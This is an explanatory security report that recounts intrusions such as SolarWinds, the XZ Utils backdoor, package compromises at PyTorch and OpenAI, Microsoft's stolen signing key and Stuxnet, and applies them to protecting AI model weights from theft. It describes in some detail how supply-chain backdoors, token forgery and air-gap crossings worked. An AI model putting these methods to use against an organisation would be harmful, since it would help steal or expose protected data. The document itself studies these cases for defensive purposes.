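FireEye, the company that solved the case, is in the business of investigating break-ins. It handled more than 1,000 of them in 2020 and already had the right equipment and specialists. Most of the other victims learned that they had been breached from the authorities or from companies such as FireEye and Microsoft. Few AI developers could have assigned 100 experienced investigators to one odd phone registration, and even fewer would have suspected the program that monitored their network.

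### How long the intruders stayed

The attackers' dwell time at SolarWinds was about 23 months, from January 2019 to 12 December 2020. Investigators first dated the start to September 2019, which would make it 15 months. The longer figure is better supported but may still be too short, because SolarWinds dated the surveillance to "at least" nine months before the trial run.

Nobody has published a full list of when the intruders entered the chosen customers' networks, but the dates of the updates limit how long they could have been inside. A customer that installed the update signed on 24 March could have had an active back door by early April, a dwell time of about eight months. One that installed the last tampered release in June would have had intruders for five or six months at most. Dwell times were shorter for customers that updated late or that the intruders left alone for a while.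 Around six months is therefore a fair guess for a typical victim breached through Orion.

FireEye's case roughly fits this. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that Mandia told the Senate the intruders had been in the company's network for "several months". But they were active for only about three hours on one day, and then a week might pass before they came back for another couple of hours. Months inside a network can therefore include very few hours of work, which matters a lot to a thief who has to move a very large file.

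### What AI developers can do about trusted suppliers

An AI developer runs a lot of software it did not write, such as programs that monitor its computers, scan them for malware or manage its employees' logins. Several of these programs need broad access to work, so an attacker who compromises a supplier can use that access to get into the developer's systems.

The easiest defence is to stop such products from connecting to the internet. Senator Ron Wyden told the hearing that the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the back door could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, agreed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work.

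Wyden considered this basic security that other agencies should have followed. Mandia, Smith and Kurtz were less impressed by the firewalls that enforce such restrictions. Mandia's company ran more than 600 practice break-ins a year for its customers, and he said a firewall had never stopped one. FireEye and CrowdStrike had some commercial interest in this view because they sold products that detect intruders, but it doesn't really contradict Wyden's. A determined attacker can usually find a way around a firewall, and as many as 30% of the victims were breached by other routes. But the tampered update depended on a connection that many customers had no need to allow. Blocking such connections would have defeated this back door, and it would also make it harder to move terabytes of weights out of an AI developer's network.

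Keeping outside products off the machines that store the weights would also help, but intruders could still forge identities. Google's BeyondCorp system decides what each person can access by checking their identity and their device. If intruders control the login system, they can pass the identity check as any researcher. The login system therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights.

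Customers can do much less about the supplier's build process. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three without being detected. A developer can ask its suppliers to do the same, though it will have trouble checking that they do. It should also protect its own build systems this way, since SolarWinds warned that its old process was common throughout the industry.

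### Which category of attacker this was

The operation falls between OC4 and OC5. Its size points to OC5. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft's engineers had estimated, from the work that went into the attacks, that at least 1,000 skilled engineers took part. RAND gives a figure of 1,000 people for an OC5 operation and 100 for OC4. The preparation also took longer than the one year RAND allows for OC4. But Microsoft's figure is an informed guess, and victims have a reason to describe their attackers as formidable. Smith said only that Microsoft had asked others about the estimate and nobody had suggested it was wrong.

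The methods look more like OC4 than RAND's top category, which is for attackers with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, described the campaign as a combination of methods that his company had seen attackers use for years. The intruders stood out for how carefully they combined and hid these methods.

The effort was also spread over many targets. Even if Microsoft's estimate of 1,000 engineers is right, that is roughly ten for each of the about 100 victims, although much of the engineers' work served the attacks on all of them. For a single company, this was probably an OC4 attack that benefited from a much larger programme. A state whose main goal was to steal one AI developer's weights could assign far more people to that developer than seem to have worked on any single victim in 2020.

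## XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024: a stranger gains control of widely shared code

SolarWinds was a company with contracts and security staff, but volunteers write much of the other software that companies depend on and publish it for anyone to use. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of one such package, XZ Utils, and hid a back door in it. Many specialists suspect a state, but nobody has publicly shown that any government was responsible.

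XZ Utils compresses files. Its main author, Lasse Collin, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the compressed files are about 70% as large as those made by the older program gzip. The format became a common way to pack software for Linux, the free operating system that many of the internet's servers run on.

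A Linux system consists of thousands of packages from separate projects, which organisations such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora assemble and distribute. Many packages rely on others. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. On some systems, including Debian and Fedora, even the remote login program loaded XZ's code. Logging in needs no compression, but the distributors had added a feature to the program that relied on another package, which in turn relied on XZ. Anyone who controlled XZ could therefore tamper with the program that checks who may log in to a server.

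### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only its maintainers can accept it. XZ's only maintainer was Collin, who worked on it as an unpaid hobby.

Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021, and more followed. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens wrote to the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested again that Collin hand over part of the work. Within days, Collin told the list that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

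Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake, and cites the reporter Brian Krebs, who observed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in stolen databases. By the end of 2022, 14 months after that first change, Jia Tan could alter the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023 and gained control of the project's web page in January 2024, while doing real work throughout. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 changes by Jia Tan across several projects.

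### The back door and the half-second delay

In late February 2024, Jia Tan added the back door, disguised as files for testing the program, and published a new release the next day. The back door would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in. A reader of the public source code would have had trouble finding it, because the part that activated it was only in the packaged release. Collin, writing as Larhzu, states that Jia Tan created and signed both tampered releases, so the signatures were genuine, as they were with SolarWinds.

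Jia Tan then lobbied the distributors to adopt the new version. An account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to take it, and other unknown accounts supported the request. On 28 March Jia Tan made the same request to Ubuntu. The same day, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, privately reported the back door.

Freund had noticed over several weeks that remote logins on his test systems used too much computing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems in XZ. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that the problem was in XZ itself. The tampered versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, and no victim is publicly known.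 Ubuntu still postponed a test version of its next major release by a week to rebuild all its packages.

### How lucky the discovery was

In *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) credits the catch to a chain of luck and to Freund's instinct. Luck clearly played a large part, but problems had also appeared outside Freund's test systems. Memory errors in XZ had begun to show up on Red Hat's systems on 4 March. Jia Tan offered a misleading fix and then published a second release that fixed the real cause.

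Other developers had also decided, for unrelated reasons, to remove the link between the login program and XZ, which would have stopped the back door from working on newer systems. Cox cites speculation that this made the attacker hurry. If so, haste may have contributed to the errors Freund noticed. If Freund had missed the back door, someone else might have found it a few months later, but by then it could have been on a great many servers.

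The XZ case provides very little evidence about how many similar attempts exist, because it is consistent with both high and low rates of discovery. If half of all such campaigns are discovered, one known case suggests roughly one more that nobody has found. If only one in twenty is discovered, it suggests about nineteen.

There is slight evidence of other attempts. In April 2024, two open-source foundations reported a failed takeover attempt at another project and warned that XZ might not be an isolated incident, in an alert that Openwall (2024) passed on to its security mailing list. Maintainers who have read about Jia Tan are probably harder to fool now, but future attackers can also learn from the half-second delay that exposed the back door.

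### Why many specialists suspect a state

Jia Tan worked for 28 months before adding the back door, a long time for a criminal to wait for income, and nobody has visibly profited. The supporting identities left almost no trace outside the campaign. The secret key would have kept the access exclusive, as an intelligence service would want. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought the pattern fitted APT29, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation.

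The lack of profit is weaker evidence of state involvement than it seems, because Freund exposed the back door less than five weeks after its release. A criminal group could have been planning to sell the access or use it to steal money. The campaign also may not have needed a large organisation. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024) lists 690 changes under Jia Tan's name, fewer than one a day. One skilled programmer could manage that and write the complaining emails too. Speakers in a discussion published by the security company Duo thought Jia Tan could be one person or an entire team.

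The time stamps on those changes are weak evidence of where the attacker came from, because the attacker could set the clock to anything. All but 14 of the 690 give a time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which covers China, the Philippines and part of Siberia. The other 14 are two or three hours ahead, which matches eastern Europe in winter and summer. Some people therefore suspect China, and others suspect an eastern European who occasionally forgot to change the clock.

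An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that the attack was unusually sophisticated but saw no sign yet of whether a state was behind it. More than two years later, Mastronardi reports that nobody has identified the operator. A state still seems more likely than not, mainly because the operator was so patient, but the evidence is much weaker than for Aurora or SolarWinds.

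If the suspicion that a state was behind the XZ Utils attack is wrong, AI developers have more to worry about, because it would mean that a small private group can gain control of widely shared code. RAND's experts already considered this route feasible for organised criminals.

### Why AI developers are exposed

An AI developer writes only part of the software it uses to train and run its models. The rest includes general frameworks such as PyTorch, which supplies the mathematics for building and training models. Each framework brings in other packages that the developer's engineers may never have heard of. Some of this code runs on the machines that load the weights, where a back door would already be behind the narrow interface meant to prevent access to the full weight file. Other packages run on engineers' laptops or on the systems that build the company's apps, where a thief can find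 credentials for the next step of the attack.

PyTorch itself was compromised in December 2022. The test version it publishes every night relied on a component called torchtriton. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index of Python software, and for about five days Linux users who installed the test version got that package instead. According to PyTorch (2022), the malicious code collected the user's name and settings, keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It ran only if the user's program loaded torchtriton, and the stable versions of PyTorch were unaffected.

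The package could not have stolen a frontier model because it skipped files of 100 kilobytes or more, but login keys are far below that limit. The security company Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Nobody seems to have blamed a state.

### Two package compromises at OpenAI in 2026

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a package that helps programs exchange data over the web, and published two malicious versions, which stayed up for about three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two release lines are normally downloaded over 100 million and 83 million times a week. It attributes the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea, because the malware and some of the servers resembled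 ones the group had used before. It also describes the group as financially motivated, so the usual distinction between spies and thieves doesn't work well here.

SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Huntress had found signs of compromise on 135 machines. The malicious version ran in an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. That process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI, which an attacker could have used to pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, based on the order in which things ran, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. The company blamed its own settings, which had let the process download a newly released version of an outside package without a waiting period.

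Six weeks later, on 11 May, it happened again, and this time the attackers got something. They published 84 malicious files in packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that they did this within six minutes through TanStack's own release system, without needing a stolen password. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which hit more than 170 packages that day. Larsen and colleagues connect TeamPCP's earlier attacks with stolen credentials and extortion, which suggests crime rather than espionage.

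The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iOS and Android apps, so OpenAI began replacing them. It found no sign that the attackers had taken other code, customer data or intellectual property, or had used the credentials.

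These are OpenAI's own findings, although it hired an outside firm to help investigate. Nothing public suggests that the attackers came close to accessing any weights, but stealing credentials from internal repositories might well count as a success by RAND's definition.

After Axios, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that block very new packages, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI believes the settings would have prevented the download.

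### How much a waiting period helps

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes another attack on AI developers' tools, in October 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that many AI developers use. The project had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. An unidentified attacker used it to gain control of the project's code and release a version that stole credentials. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use.

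In the same month, *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a tampered extension for Anthropic's coding tool sent developers' data to an attacker. *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (Novaknown, 2026) reported that in November a Microsoft package for building AI agents, downloaded about 41,000 times a week, contained code that stole credentials.

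For several of these cases, the public record shows how long the tampered version was available before somebody caught it.

| Package | Time before removal or public warning | Would a one-week wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test version, 2022 | About five days | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Just under five weeks | No |
| Axios, 2026 | About three hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About two hours | Yes |

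Waiting a short time before installing a new version works well against attackers who grab what they can before anyone notices. It does much less against patient attackers, such as the SolarWinds intruders, and a developer should expect a state that wants its weights to be patient. Waiting also depends on other people installing the new version and examining it closely, as Freund did. And it delays fixes for known flaws, which is a real drawback on a laptop that is online all day.

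That drawback is smaller on the machines that hold the weights, if the developer keeps those machines off the internet and runs few programs on them. The developer could wait months before installing most updates there, and could build packages from public source code instead of trusting the maintainer's finished release. Building from the public code would have left out the part that activated the XZ back door, but it would not help against a maintainer who put the whole back door in the public code and relied on nobody reading it.

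## Microsoft, 2023 to 2024: a stolen signing key and a neglected test account

AI developers also have to trust their cloud providers. OpenAI has used Microsoft's cloud for years, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft discovered two intrusions by state attackers. A group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used one of the company's own keys to read American officials' email. A Russian group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, got in through an old test account and read the email of Microsoft's senior staff.

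### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to an online service, a login system checks their password and any second proof of identity. It then issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the person, and signs it with a secret number called a signing key. The service checks only that the signature is genuine and never sees the password.

Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens in other people's names, and changing a password doesn't shut them out. The SolarWinds intruders did something similar to some victims, but they used secrets that each belonged to a single organisation, while Storm-0558 had a key that belonged to the provider, Microsoft.

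### How one key reached so many accounts

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail addresses. Organisations' accounts had separate keys, so the stolen key should not have worked on a government department's accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board traced the failure to an old key and a missing check.

Microsoft replaced the keys for organisations' accounts automatically, but its staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 they stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. The 2016 key was due to retire in March 2021 but stayed valid, and Microsoft had no alert for old keys.

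Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains the missing check. In 2018 the company began to publish in one place the information needed to check both kinds of signature, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Its standard code checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was valid for that type of account. When the email service switched to the shared system in 2022, its developers assumed that the standard code made both checks.

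As a result, the key could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The intruders used it on accounts at 22 organisations and on 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

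Those numbers are small compared with what the group could have reached, so they are a poor guide to the damage such a key could do. Microsoft thinks the intruders were selective about their targets to lower the risk of discovery. The company is also confident that they read only email, although the Board notes that the key would have worked on other applications that trusted it, including some made by other firms.

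### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security staff saw something odd in its email system. The next day, an alarm they had built, called Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. For the alarm, the staff had used a log of access to each mailbox to learn which programs normally opened messages and to flag anything unusual. The alarm had been wrong before, and the activity could have been innocent, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

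By 19 June the department had confirmed that the intruders accessed six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It later found seven more.

The State Department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive subscription. Few, if any, of the other victims had done so, and the Board heard that few organisations examined the log in detail anyway. The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so it noticed them within about two days. By contrast, the Commerce Department learned of its intrusion when Microsoft told it on 23 June, 17 days after the intruders entered its email. Microsoft could not supply the missing log afterwards because it had never collected it for customers without the subscription.

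Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or taken over someone's device. On 26 June it realised that they were using tokens its login system had never issued, signed with a Microsoft key. It cut them off by the end of the month. They almost immediately began trying to trick their way back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the fix worked.

The first known access was on 15 May, a month before the State Department noticed anything. The intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. But the group also set up its first known server for the operation on 15 May, so a much earlier start is less likely.

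An AI developer could copy the State Department's approach by logging every program that reads its weights and investigating any that doesn't normally do so. This should be easier with weights than with email, because far fewer programs have a good reason to read them.

### Why Microsoft could not explain the theft

Microsoft kept its signing keys in a restricted part of its network. Staff needed background checks, separate accounts and physical login devices to work there, and they couldn't use email or browse the web from it. The company found no sign that anyone had broken into the signing system. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months later.

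In September 2023, Microsoft published the explanation it considered most probable for how the key was stolen. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, which mistakenly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to an internet-connected network to investigate the crash. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

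Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024. It said then that its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes had let the key out of the protected network and that the intruders had reached it through the engineer's account.

Storm-0558 did break into the engineer's account. Microsoft had bought the engineer's employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and given the engineer access to its corporate network without noticing that the group had already compromised the engineer's device. The group was inside the network from April to August 2021 and obtained sensitive information about login systems.

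But Microsoft links this intrusion to the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the same group. That is weak evidence, since the group may have broken in at other times without being caught. The group's interest in login systems in 2021 makes the link somewhat more likely. If Microsoft is right, the thieves had the key for at least 21 months before its first known use, and it still worked then.

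Model weights could leak in the same way. A computer running a model has at least part of the weights in memory, so a snapshot of that memory taken after a crash may contain them. Engineers have good reasons to copy such snapshots to a machine where they can study them. A developer that guards only the official weight files could lose its weights through a snapshot that nobody realized contained them.

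The missing logs also matter. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep records of all access to their signing keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. An AI developer would need similar records of access to its weights.

### What the Review Board concluded

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It identified several ways the company could have stopped the attack. If Microsoft had replaced its keys automatically, or had an alarm for old ones, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If the email service had checked the type of key, the intruders could not have read any organisation's email. If Microsoft had been able to recognise tokens it had not issued, it would probably have stopped the intrusion or discovered it without a customer's help.

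The Board also spoke to the other large American cloud companies and found that each technical measure it recommended was already in use by at least one of them. Amazon, for example, gives customers separate keys for each user and signs each request so that it authorises only one specific action. These companies compete with Microsoft and were describing their own systems, so the comparison may be biased in their favour. But replacing old keys is basic practice, and Microsoft already did it automatically for organisations' accounts, so the criticism of Microsoft would stand without the comparison.

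The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan and timeline for security reforms, and that the company consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs.

By then Microsoft had fixed the missing check, replaced its other signing keys and made the more detailed logs available to more customers. In November 2023 it had also announced a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative, but the second intrusion began that same month. Robert Joyce, who served on the Board, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations.

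### The neglected test account

In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an account in an old test environment at Microsoft. The American and British governments identify this group as part of the SVR, the Russian agency behind the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) confirms that the account did not require a second proof of identity. The environment also contained an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and the intruders used it to get into staff email.

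Microsoft detected the intruders on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after they got in. Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion a week later and reported that they had read a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in its security and legal departments. The intruders had first looked for what Microsoft knew about them.

The SVR had prepared for more than a year at SolarWinds, but it got into Microsoft by guessing a password. Microsoft's rules would have required a second proof of identity for a new account of the same kind in 2024, but nobody had applied them to the old one. The application's leftover permissions were the more damaging failure, because without them the intruders would have been stuck in a test environment.

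Microsoft removed the intruders from the email accounts on about 13 January, but the attack continued. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the intruders had used information from the stolen emails to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained passwords or keys that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The group had also increased its attempts to guess passwords, by as much as tenfold in February. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company was still trying to evict the intruders and would not describe the source code they had reached.

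In January, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached source code, customers' systems or AI systems. That may have been true at the time, since the intruders seem to have used the stolen secrets later. In March, Microsoft repeated this only for the systems it runs for customers and did not mention AI systems. Nothing public suggests that the intruders reached any weights, but the January statement is weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

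In both intrusions, Microsoft had much stronger protection elsewhere. It guarded its signing system closely but kept an old key valid, and it required stronger login security for new accounts but not for an old test account. AI developers also accumulate test accounts, abandoned experiments and programs with more access than they need. Any of these that can still read the weights, or change who can, needs the same protection as the main system, though deleting it is usually easier.

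### The theft from RSA in 2011

Twelve years earlier, the theft from RSA had shown the danger of losing login secrets. On 17 March 2011, the company announced that intruders had taken information about SecurID, its devices for generating login codes. General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, blamed China at a Senate hearing a year later, according to Breaking Defense's *China attacked internet security company RSA* (2012).

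In *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, RSA told customers it was confident that the stolen information was not enough for a successful direct attack on them, but warned that it could help in a broader one. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* reports that RSA then offered to replace virtually all of the 40 million devices in use. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) describes a narrower offer, to customers focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks.

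Accounts of the damage differ. RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that he knew of only one attack that had used the stolen information, and that the target had reported the attack had failed. But Alexander (2012) told the Senate in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* that intruders had breached the systems of some users outside the Defense Department. Alexander probably had better information, and RSA had a reputation to protect, but neither Coviello nor Alexander named the victims.

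RSA caught its intruders during the attack and could warn customers quickly, whereas Microsoft learned that its key had been stolen only after someone had used it. Both companies could make the stolen data much less useful by replacing devices or keys, but an AI developer can't do this with stolen weights.

### What a break-in at a cloud provider would expose

Neither Microsoft intrusion is known to have exposed an AI developer's weights. Storm-0558 used its key only to read email, and the Board does not report that the key could open the kind of storage where a developer would keep a model. A future intruder with a different key might have more access. How much that access would expose depends on who can decrypt the weights and where they can do it.

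Cloud companies encrypt the files they store, but by default they also hold the decryption keys. This arrangement protects the files from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who can pass as an authorised user, because the system decrypts the files for them.

A developer can instead keep its decryption keys outside the provider's control, so that an intruder who copies the stored file from the provider gets only encrypted data. This works only if the developer's key system does not release keys to anyone who logs in through the provider, since an intruder who can forge the provider's tokens could then request them. Some services let customers manage their own keys but still store them with the provider, which gives less protection against this kind of attack.

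Someone who controls the provider's machines could still read the weights from memory while the model runs, because ordinary computers have to decrypt them to use them. Some newer processors and AI chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. The developer's key system releases the key after the chip sends it a signed report of what software is running. A provider's administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, should then be unable to read the weights.

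| What an intruder at the provider might reach | Provider holds the keys | Developer holds the keys | Developer holds the keys and the hardware protects data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Readable | Scrambled | Scrambled |
| Weights in the memory of a running machine | Readable | Readable | Scrambled, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Staff email and documents kept with the same provider | Readable | Usually readable | Usually readable |

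The hardware protection also has weaknesses. Researchers have broken earlier versions of it, in some cases using physical access to the machine. Some of the provider's staff have that access. The protection also depends on the chip maker's signing keys, so it replaces trust in one company's master secret with trust in another's. It does not stop an intruder who takes over the developer's own software, because that software has to work with the decrypted weights.

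An AI developer's email could give an intruder a route to the weights, though this is easy to overlook because the email contains no weights itself. Midnight Blizzard used secrets it found in Microsoft's email to reach source code, and an intruder could do the same to an AI developer whose engineers email each other passwords or keys. Encrypting the weights separately would not help if the decryption key were in someone's inbox.

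A developer could avoid depending on a cloud provider by running its own data centres, but it would then have to protect them itself, and the large providers have far more security staff and experience than most AI developers. Most developers are probably safer staying with a good provider and keeping the keys themselves. If a developer stores its weights with several providers, each one has to be secure enough, because a thief needs only one copy.

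## Tampered hardware and isolated networks: Stuxnet, Crypto AG and intercepted equipment

A developer that keeps its own decryption keys still has to trust the machines that use them. Other companies design, build and deliver those machines, and intelligence agencies have tampered with equipment both at the maker and on its way to the customer. Agencies have also reached computers with no internet connection. The best-documented operations are those of the United States and its allies, largely because secret files about them leaked. They show what a very capable state can do, but are much weaker evidence of what any particular rival of the United States has done.

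### How Stuxnet reached an isolated site

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in June 2010, tampered with the small industrial computers that control machinery, most likely the centrifuges in which Iran enriched uranium. Most specialists believe the United States and Israel made it. Its route into the plant matters more here than the sabotage, because the targeted computers had no internet connection and something or someone had to carry it in.

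Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011) used the logs in 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers released new versions in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010, and infected one of the organisations with all three.

Symantec did not name the five, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) gave their probable identities, based on the names of their computers and networks. Four were Iranian industrial automation companies, which design or install control systems for other companies' plants. The fifth was most probably Kalaye Electric, which made Iran's centrifuges, though another company with a similar name also fits. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers infected these companies to get into facilities they could not reach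 over the internet, and that this probably worked.

Nobody outside the operation saw how Stuxnet reached the isolated computers. Symantec thinks removable drives carried it there, because Stuxnet could copy itself onto such drives and engineers use them to move files to machines that are never online. Symantec labels its wider scenario, in which a contractor or insider brought Stuxnet in, as speculation. Drives probably do not explain every infection. One copy infected its first computer about 12 hours after the attackers built it, which Kaspersky considers too quick for a USB stick to have travelled from the attackers to the victim.

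Press accounts say the Stuxnet operation also used a human recruit. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that the CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, asked the Dutch service AIVD for help in 2004. Their unnamed intelligence sources said that an Iranian engineer recruited by the AIVD posed as a mechanic to get into the enrichment plant at Natanz and supplied data that Stuxnet's developers needed. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later reported that the recruit was instead a Dutch engineer at a transport company in Dubai, who installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. Ralph Langner, who had analysed the program in depth, objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet.

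| Claim | What it rests on | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet spread from five organisations with a presence in Iran | Logs inside thousands of copies, which Symantec and Kaspersky analysed separately | High |
| Four of the five worked in industrial automation | Kaspersky's identification from computer and network names | Fairly high |
| Removable drives carried it to the isolated computers | Inference from the ways the program could spread | Fairly high |
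| Dutch intelligence recruited someone who got into Natanz | Two press investigations that relied heavily on unnamed sources | Moderate |
| The recruit brought Stuxnet in with a water pump | One of de Volkskrant's sources, whom Langner disputes | Low |

The dates in the press accounts fit Symantec's finding that an older version of Stuxnet was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. But Symantec had published those dates well before either story appeared, so the match is less independent than it looks.

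Natanz still needed outside firms to supply and maintain its equipment, and any firm that serves an isolated site is a possible way in. The case is a weaker guide to theft than to intrusion. Although Stuxnet collected engineering files, the operation mainly required getting a small program into the site, while a thief who wants model weights also has to get terabytes of data out.

### Crypto AG, the supplier that two intelligence agencies owned

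The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, could get many governments' secrets more easily because they owned the company that sold those governments their encryption. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, supplied cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020) told the story in *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on an internal CIA history and a German one. The two agencies bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, roughly $50 million in today's money, and a law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the new owners. Only one member of the board knew of the CIA's involvement.

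American influence went back to at least 1951, when the founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. By 1967 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, was designing the inner workings of a Crypto product. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018, after about 48 years.

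The rigged machines had a subtle weakness rather than a crude back door. They scrambled messages with what looked like an endless stream of random characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. This sometimes cut months of code-breaking to seconds. The NSA still had to intercept the messages. The company made secure versions for friendly governments.

At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis, recalled being able to answer about 85% of President Carter's questions on how Iran's leaders were reacting. The company also made millions in profit, which the agencies spent on other operations.

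The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. Other customers were slower to act on their doubts. In 1986 President Reagan made clear in a speech that the United States had read Libyan messages, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. Iran waited six years before arresting one of the company's salesmen, who did not know the machines were rigged. Nigeria bought a large shipment that yielded no intelligence for two years, until a company representative found it in a warehouse, still in its packaging.

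Crypto AG's foreign ownership is beyond serious doubt. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, found that the CIA history was authentic but contained errors about Switzerland. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) also described the joint American and German ownership as fact. Claims about how much intelligence the operation produced are less certain, since they come mostly from people who ran it and were proud of it.

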